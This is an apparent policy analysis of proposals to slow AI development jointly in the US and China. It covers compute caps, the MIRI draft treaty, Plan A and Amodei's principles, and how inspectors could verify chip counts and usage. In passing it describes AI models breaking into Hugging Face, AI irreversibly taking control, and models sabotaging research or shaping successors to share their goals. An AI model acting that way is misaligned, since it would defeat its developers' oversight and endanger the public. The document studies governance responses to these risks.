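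mtslive also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would leave Chinese companies with less to copy and preserve the lead. It would do little for safety, though. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are worried about AI research inside the laboratories.

The risk of theft is a stronger reason to slow down. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies cannot yet protect their models against hackers working for a state, so if they race ahead, China may get each new capability soon afterwards. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. Anthropic gave alignment and better protection of its model weights as the two main reasons for its six-week delay. If companies did not improve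 their security, a slowdown would leave the same models exposed for longer.

### More Chinese investment makes a joint deal more valuable

American rules would be enough if Chinese companies could not build dangerous systems, but the more those companies invest, the more of the total risk lies outside American control. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, each of three American companies runs a 1% risk per month that AI irreversibly takes control. Over 17 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. If two Chinese companies ran the same monthly risk over the same period, the total would rise to 57%. If the three American companies then stopped completely, 29% would remain. The calculation assumes that the companies' risks are independent and that Chinese models become just as dangerous, which an American halt might delay.

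Chinese companies may also be less careful. Anthropic, which competes with them, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test is more relevant to misuse than to loss of control. But even if Chinese companies were as careful as American ones, a second group of developers would add to the risk.

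Anthropic warns that if the United States and China were neck and neck in AI, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described similar pressure in a blog post. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still advance. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). One researcher's post does not show what DeepSeek's managers think, but his reasoning closely resembles that of the American employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

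The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could also provide years of extra time, and potentially decades, while domestic pacing can provide at most a year or so. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause would require well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would need to take part.

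Rising investment does not necessarily make China more willing to sign a slowdown agreement. A country that expects to catch up in two years has a reason to wait, because an agreement today would lock in its inferior position. China's foreign ministry has dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think this response reflects current US–China relations and could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

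If they are right, Beijing might become interested in a deal only when Chinese models were already close to being dangerous, leaving little time to negotiate. This is the best reason to call a deal urgent now, even though China is behind. The two governments could work out terms before either felt ready to adopt them.

### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 instead recommend securing an American lead first. If Washington stopped chip smuggling, remote access to American chips and large-scale distillation, that lead might be 12 to 24 months. In the simple calculation, it would last one to two years if American companies halted development and two to four if they continued at half speed, which would give them time to be careful. Anthropic also thinks useful talks with China are most likely when the American advantage is large.

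Amodei expects a compute advantage to compound as AI does more of the research, so his September essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believes such measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

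The tighter controls may be having some effect. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would still be well short of Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months.

Critics object that trying to widen the lead intensifies the race. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is only a possibility, but it would do so much harm that even a small chance matters. It also becomes more likely as the lead approaches the size that Anthropic wants.

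A milder form of the objection is that export controls push China to build its own chips faster. Astral Codex Ten finds this unconvincing because China wants to be self-sufficient anyway. Beijing has since kept out American chips that Chinese companies had ordered, which supports that view. The controls have probably harmed US–China relations more than they have changed China's industrial policy.

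The United States can seek China's cooperation on AI while restricting China's development. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents but kept its export controls, a combination that Amodei welcomed. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Global Times, calls it contradictory to seek cooperation while imposing restrictions. Doing both is awkward, and it feeds Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown is another form of containment.

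Timing is a bigger problem for Anthropic's plan. The company's scenarios describe a large lead in 2028, but the dangerous swarm of AI agents that Amodei described in September could arrive in 2027. If he is right, the United States cannot spend two years widening its lead before slowing down. His own three steps avoid this problem because he wants companies to accept limits while the controls take effect.

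A wider lead would also make caution possible but not guarantee it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another, and each could use the extra time to advance faster. Without domestic limits, the policy might widen the lead but not slow AI development.

### Companies and local governments with money at stake

Large investments in AI give investors a reason to oppose a slowdown, because they would lose money. The best-documented examples are American. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials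 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was only a sales pitch.

Some people who oppose AI safety regulation because of Chinese competition also want to sell China chips. David Sacks argued against regulation on those grounds while serving as the White House's AI adviser, but he also tried to loosen export controls. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, unrestricted sales would shrink the American compute advantage far more than safety rules would. Sacks's positions are consistent in that he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to develop its own. Nvidia, which wants the sales, has made the same argument.

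Evidence of similar lobbying in China is scarce, so one has to infer companies' interests from their accounts. Z.AI would have much to lose from a limit on frontier training, because investors value it at hundreds of times its 2025 revenue, presumably for models it has not yet built. Alibaba could tolerate such a limit more easily, since it can keep renting out servers and selling access to existing models. An agreement that capped spending in both countries might even suit Alibaba, whose finance chief wants free cash flow to turn positive soon.

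Local governments are in a similar position to Alibaba. They have subsidised data centres and need tenants for them. If companies could still run AI models for hospitals and factories during a slowdown, most of those data centres would stay useful. A cap on the total number of chips would hurt local governments much more.

Beijing has also shown that it can overrule its largest technology companies, since it has kept most of their H200s in Hong Kong. But enforcing a training limit for years would be harder than stopping shipments at the border.

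If resistance to a slowdown grows with investment, it should be greater in the United States than in China, because US investment is several times larger and companies can lobby openly. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". A company may accept limits that also bind its competitors, especially if it can keep selling what it has already built. Commercial interests therefore count more against a badly designed agreement than against agreements in general. They are also a reason to act early, because every new data centre adds creditors, suppliers and officials who need it to succeed.

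### The level of spending and its growth

Chinese spending is low compared with America's, which makes a short unilateral slowdown less risky. But rapid growth in that spending can make a slowdown riskier. If Chinese spending doubles in 2026, as Moody's expects, more developers will be able to afford large training runs, and the American government will have less reason to assume that today's lead will last another two years.

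Chinese spending closes the gap only if it grows faster than American spending, which Moody's does not expect in 2027. If Moody's is right, China would have more compute than before but a smaller share of the two countries' total. The smaller share would help the United States keep its lead, but it would not stop Chinese companies from building a dangerous model.

Absolute compute matters more for that danger than the ratio does. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a Chinese company could use the same chips next year to train a model that would take six times as much compute today. Chinese companies could therefore reach a dangerous level while falling further behind. Unilateral US restraint would then look safer because the US lead had grown, but a joint agreement would be more necessary.

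At the end of 2026, China is far behind in compute, but its models are closer than its compute would suggest. The table shows how the choice changes under different assumed leads and speeds, assuming no diffusion. In the "far behind" case, the leader is twelve months ahead and the follower moves at half the leader's full speed. In the "closing fast" case, the leader is six months ahead and the follower moves at one and a half times the leader's full speed.

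| Chinese compute | Time to catch the United States | If the United States slows alone | If both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 24 months after a halt; never at half speed | Affordable for a year or more if export controls hold | Reduces immediate risk only a little, but leaves time to prepare; China may refuse to fix its inferior position |
| Closing fast | 4 months after a halt; 6 at half speed | Safe only for short delays, which could be used to open talks | Most urgent, because American options are shrinking; China may prefer to wait |
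| Equal | No lead to use up | Puts the United States behind at once | The only restraint that costs neither side its position; equal limits are easier to justify, but cheating could quickly give either side the lead |

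## What an agreement would have to limit

An agreement to slow both countries down has to limit something that inspectors can count or assessors can judge. Supporters of pacing have not settled on what that is. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed mechanism later if nobody develops a good one now.

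### The main options

A cap on training compute limits how many FLOP anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a cap from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until developers can build it safely. Its researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas compute is fairly easy to define and measure. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1974 when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which spared them from arguing over which bombs were too powerful. The main gap in a training cap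 is that it doesn't cover inference, the running of a model that is already trained. A company could use an existing model to write large amounts of practice data and then train on the best of it in a smaller run.

A limit on total compute, or on newly installed compute, would close that gap because training and inference use the same chips. But it would restrict a hospital's data centre as much as an AI laboratory's. It would also tend to keep each country's share of compute where it is now, and Chinese companies use only 13% or 14% of the world's AI compute.

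A compromise is to regulate how companies divide their compute without limiting the total, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal that 70% should serve outside customers. The same percentage would affect the two countries differently. If Alibaba's customers already use 70% to 85% of its compute, as a remark by its former Qwen lead suggests, a 70% minimum would change little for Alibaba. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and would have to cut that share to 30% or less.

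The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the American debate. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The rule should also appeal to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, because it will slow progress very little if they are right. But auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research, which is difficult because companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data.

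A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that its next step is acceptably safe. If a government required one before each step, companies would slow down only where the danger justified it, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even when these were less efficient. The AI Futures Project called a version of this its best guess at the ideal system. However, Lifland now prefers limits on research compute, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls. Assessors can disagree about the same evidence, which should not happen when inspectors count the same chips. Such disagreements would be a bigger problem between the US and China than within one country, since the two governments would first have to agree on the assessors.

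Limits on deployment are the easiest to check, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. But they do not restrict AI research inside the laboratories, and they could even make matters worse by widening the gap between the models that researchers use and those the public knows about. The nine-month rule would probably narrow that gap, because companies would usually release a model before they were allowed to use it for research.

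### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft combines a cap on training with controls on chips and research, and would keep them in place for as long as superintelligence remained too dangerous to build, potentially for decades. The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only methods on an approved list |
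| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times that much, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use a hundred times the limit. Developers could not get around the cap by training with less precise numbers, such as the 4-bit numbers Moonshot has used, because each operation would still count in full.

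Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose that size to match the training limits. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, but the treaty's governing council could limit yearly output to stop any country from stockpiling them for a sudden race. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

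### How a compute cap wears away

A fixed cap becomes looser every year because developers learn to get more from the same compute. If Ho and colleagues are right that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed will take 10²⁴ / 6ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

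| Years after signing | Same capability at sixfold gains (FLOP) | Time needed on 16 H100s | Same capability at threefold gains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 3.7 × 10²² |

To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to the figure in the second column. By the third year, the cap would be below the 10²² reporting threshold, so developers would not have to report runs at the cap. A cluster too small to declare could finish such a run in about three days. With threefold gains, the cap would fall below the threshold after a little more than four years.

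If the parties instead left the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and training efficiency rose sixfold a year, then after about two years and seven months a legal run would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some efficiency gains may help only large runs, so small runs might improve more slowly.

The draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has become less strict since MIRI published it in November 2025. After a year of sixfold efficiency gains, 10²⁴ FLOP achieves about as much as 6 × 10²⁴ did with the methods of that time. That is more than DeepSeek used for R1 or OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss-120B, both of which the cap would have ruled out. A treaty signed today would need a cap of about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to be as strict as MIRI intended.

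The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, Washington and Beijing must both agree. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, the cap would have to fall by 83% every year, and either government could block the cut. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. Soon after that, it would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

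### Why drafters turn to research, and what that costs

An agreement could slow efficiency gains instead of chasing them. If limits on research reduced the gains from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would take more than eleven years to reach the 10²² line. Limits might also prevent sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size could come with little warning.

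MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to spread training across scattered sites. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. An international office would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop.

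Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them would also need to ask what they could work on or publish. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Restrictions would also hinder safety research, because work that helps people understand a model often helps them improve it.

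The limits on chip research would apply equally to both countries but would hurt China more. Chinese chipmakers are behind, and a ban on improving production would keep them behind for as long as the treaty lasted.

AI progress has also undermined one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so a treaty could leave inference largely unrestricted. They added that this would change once models could substantially automate AI development. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic says it has crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model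 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). A treaty signed in 2027 would have to govern what existing models do as well as which new ones companies train. Scher and colleagues consider the use of existing models much harder to check, and interviews with human researchers would reveal less if AI agents did much of the work.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a different treaty, called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments use the treaty to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

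According to an *Executive summary* of the plan, each country would first publicly declare its computing infrastructure, and the whole world would temporarily stop training new models, though companies could keep running the ones they have. After long negotiations, training would resume under "total research transparency", with frontier companies publishing their algorithms and the parties able to see each other's AI research. In the scenario, the governments reach the deal in 2029 and hold AI at or below the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035. They then pause until 2040 to work on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

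Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others audit its clusters, with no global regulator, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Because a slowdown would leave many chips free for a sudden race when it ends, new data centres would have to be easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the two could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This requirement would interfere with Beijing's reported plan for a national network of AI data centres, since China would have to build new capacity abroad or give a rival the power to disable it.

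*A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, in favor of Plan A. It predicts that such a pause would eventually break down, perhaps when relations between the countries were worse, and that the chance of a successful secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted. Both objections also apply to MIRI's draft, although its halt would end once alignment research had succeeded for years.

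MIRI's draft tries to prevent efficiency gains, while Plan A would have them published. Companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms if their competitors got them free, and each government could see what was coming. But publication would also reduce the compute that a secret project needed. Plan A argues that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is convincing while the open projects are advancing, but much less so from 2035 to 2040, when they would stop and a secret project could start from everything they had published.

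### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wrote his November principles for an American law, not a treaty, and they apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They are:

1. Risk assessments. Companies assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block releases, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
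3. Embedded evaluators. The access for outside experts that Anthropic volunteered in September becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing the frontier. Once models reach certain levels of capability, companies may not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

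None of the five limits compute, so efficiency gains do not weaken them. The second and fifth depend on judgement, so they have the same problems as safety cases. The fourth is the easiest to turn into an international rule, because two governments could adopt the same number of days without first agreeing on how many chips each may have. They would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", because a company could otherwise improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, assuming it covers every step.

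As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security work. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period when AI research becomes automated, it would delay the same milestone by about two weeks.

The principles place no limits on Chinese companies, so a joint slowdown would require China to adopt similar rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer on China is tighter export controls, and that he supports three bills in Congress to tighten them.

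### What each proposal would cover in China

The table compares the three proposals on the kinds of AI activity that Chinese money pays for. The last column assumes that China has adopted Amodei's principles as its own law.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and military projects | Covered, with lighter monitoring at sensitive sites | Covered if China declares them | Not covered unless a frontier company runs them |
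| Selling access to existing models | Allowed | Allowed, even while training stops | Allowed unless a model fails its tests |
| Telecom and local-government data centres | Covered above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and audited | Not covered |
| Chinese companies' capacity abroad | Covered, but inspectors need the host country's consent | Covered once the host country joins | Covered if the law follows the company |
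| Open-weight models | Free to use; large further training banned | No new ones while training stops | Tests before release |
| Third countries | No AI chips unless they join | Those with major AI programmes or chip suppliers join later | Not covered |

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance account for between 76% and 94% of the estimated Chinese spending for 2026. An agreement with those four would cover most of the money but miss DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which spend far less and build some of China's best models. Amodei's test, whether a company is at or near the frontier, suits the Chinese industry better, as long as "near" includes companies four to eight months behind.

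State projects are the largest gap in rules written for companies. A law like Amodei's might not apply if Beijing moved frontier training to a military laboratory or a state telecom operator, or to a Pentagon project. MIRI's draft treaty formally covers state projects, but it lets the technical body use less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, while leaving monitoring weakest where a government would most want to hide something.

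The 16-chip rule covers much more than that. At the price in the university's procurement notice, 17 H200s cost about $1.1 million, so many universities and city data centres would be over the limit. They could still own their chips, but the smaller ones might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. China has many medium-sized public data centres, so it would probably have to move more chips than the United States. Hospitals and factories could still keep running the same models.

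Chinese AI companies could keep selling most of what they sell now under all three proposals. Under MIRI's draft, Alibaba could rent out servers, sell access to Qwen and adapt it for customers in runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. The draft also allows exemptions for self-driving cars and medical technology, but it does not mention recommender systems. ByteDance's recommender systems must keep learning from what users watch, and by any reasonable count that training passes 10²² FLOP quickly, so ByteDance would need an exemption for its main business. Z.AI and Moonshot would be hit hardest, because their value depends on models they have not yet built. Plan A would stop them only during its pauses, but between pauses they would have to publish the methods that set them apart. Amodei's principles would mainly mean delays and paperwork for them.

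An agreement would have to cover the computing capacity Chinese companies use abroad, because Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. By the low estimate, Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from American cloud companies, about a quarter of all the compute they are thought to use. MIRI's draft makes each country responsible for the companies under its jurisdiction, so China would be responsible for a ByteDance training run in Malaysia, but inspectors could enter the data center only if Malaysia had joined the agreement.

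No agreement can recall an open-weight model. In mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of them were public. MIRI's draft assumes people will go on using such models and caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, which is meant only to prevent large improvements. As methods improve, developers will be able to do more within that cap, as they will within the main one. Each release of a stronger open-weight model also gives further training a better starting point, so Kimi K3's release made any later treaty weaker. Amodei's tests could stop only future releases.

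Other countries could undo an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. On their assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 130 H100s for 90 days. Those chips cost roughly $4 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford. Plan A relies on the claim that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. If the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% is 200,000, enough at the same chip speed for about 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if someone could bring the chips together.

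MIRI's draft uses access to AI chips to persuade countries to join. Members could buy the chips freely, while non-members would normally get neither the chips nor the machines that make them. Restricting supply this way depends on the few places that supply the industry, above all Taiwan, whose status makes a treaty with Beijing awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Non-members could still rent compute inside member countries under supervision, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off that access too.

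## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors checking a US–China agreement would first count the AI chips that exist and find out where they are. They would then track new chips from the factory, check what the declared chips are being used for, and search for undeclared ones. They could start counting chips and visiting sites now, but the tools for checking a company's work without exposing its code and models are mostly unfinished.

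### Counting the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their records are the best place to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply this memory. If these companies and the chip designers opened their production and sales records, inspectors could add up what each buyer received and compare it with what each country declared.

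Even without such access, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

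These records would cover American chips much better than Chinese ones. Huawei's chips are made in Chinese factories, and the estimate of 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents for its 2026 output is only an inference from Nvidia's. Washington would need to see the books of Huawei and its suppliers. Smuggled chips would be even harder to track, because smugglers falsify the paperwork. According to Epoch AI's figures, China could have had between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending on how many chips had been smuggled in. Declaring smuggled chips could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would probably help.

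The computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is hard for outsiders to estimate, but it may be the easiest part of Chinese compute for Washington to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer, and whether the customer's stated use fits its line of business. Export enforcers don't do this yet, but they could under existing law. American cloud companies already know whom they bill, and the November export rule gives them a strong reason to keep good records, while Beijing has no comparable view of what American companies do.

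### Locating chips and following new ones

Inspectors would locate existing chips by taking each owner's declaration, visiting the site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because chips come from a few suppliers and a developer can spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could also use live video to check data centres in third countries such as Malaysia, as export enforcement already does to some extent.

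A chip could also report its own location. Several servers at known places would each send it a message, and it would sign its replies with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the message being sent can be no more than 500 kilometres away. This requires no site visits and reveals only a rough location. However, anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering first. The method also requires new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, so at first it would cover few existing chips.

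New chips are easier to follow. Inspectors would track each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered site, and could check a factory's reported output against its supplies. Suppose each processor needs six stacks of memory. A plant that bought 600,000 stacks and reports 80,000 finished processors must account for the other 120,000 stacks, enough for 20,000 more. Some will be faulty and some still in storage, which inspectors can check on site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this kind of tracking would be technically sufficient today, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

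Inspectors in China would have to count faulty chips carefully, since factories there produce more of them. Beijing would also reveal to Washington exactly how well its chip industry is doing, while Washington is trying to hold that industry back. To check American compliance, Chinese inspectors would want access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would be at least as awkward.

### How small a site matters

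An agreement can leave small sites off the register only if they are too slow to matter. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ operations a second with 40% utilisation does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 1,000 of them would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
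| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Suppose the parties want to ensure that no unregistered site can finish a forbidden run within a year. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must register every site with about 80 chips or more, because 29,000 chip-days spread over 365 days is 79 chips. With a cap of 10²⁶, they can ignore sites with fewer than about 7,900 chips. On the same assumptions, a site with 16 chips, MIRI's limit, would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume each chip does two and a half times as much useful work. If the parties cut the 10²⁴ cap to a sixth to keep up with better training methods, the registration threshold would fall from 80 chips to 13.

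The register would be far longer under the lower cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of them have few AI chips or none, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

A cheater could also spread a training run across several sites. Ten unregistered sites with 79 chips each could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 days if the connections between them were fast enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites when the suspected cheater is a government. A limit on each owner's unregistered chips would restrain a company but do less against a state that controls many owners.

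The table also gives the longest interval between visits that would still let inspectors catch a run before it ends. Under MIRI's cap, a site with 1,000 chips would need a visit at least every 29 days, and one with 10,000 every three days. Unannounced visits help at the smaller sites. If inspectors come at random, on average every *m* days, the chance that they arrive during a run of *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*). With weekly visits on average, this is 98% for the 1,000-chip site but only 34% for the 10,000-chip site. A site with 100,000 chips would need a visit every seven hours, which is impractical, so the largest sites need resident inspectors or instruments that record continuously. Tamper-proof records would also reveal a run after it had ended, but by then the developer would have a finished model, and copies of it would be much harder to find than a data centre.

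### What the declared chips are doing

Chips are easiest to check when they are switched off. MIRI's draft would require owners to power down any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would make sure it stays off. This would work today, but hospitals, companies and other users would lose access to the models running on those chips.

If the chips stay on, inspectors can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator lists every job its chips have done, inspectors check the list, and the two sides see whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips supplies three million chip-days in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 96% of that, so nobody could overlook it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 1%, so inspectors would have to explain more than 99% of the site's chip time to rule one out.

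*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), an American proposal, gives an idea of how accurate checks might be. Each company would log every job with its owner, chip type, time and data, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classified them honestly. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%.

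Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, still far below 66%. That is accurate enough to confirm a real slowdown but too imprecise to enforce MIRI's cap, because 6% of a 100,000-chip site's monthly capacity is enough for six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The audit would be harder at ByteDance than at Anthropic, because the auditor would have to separate language-model research from the training of systems that rank videos.

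Inspectors can test the list of jobs by re-running samples. The operator saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model, and inspectors pick segments at random, repeat them and compare the results. If 1% of the segments are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. Inspectors can also compare the declared work with the site's electricity use to check for jobs missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two checks but lists several unsolved problems, including how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. The re-runs also need a computer cluster that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one. It would probably need several kinds of Chinese chip as well as Nvidia's, because different chips round numbers differently and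 so do not give identical results.

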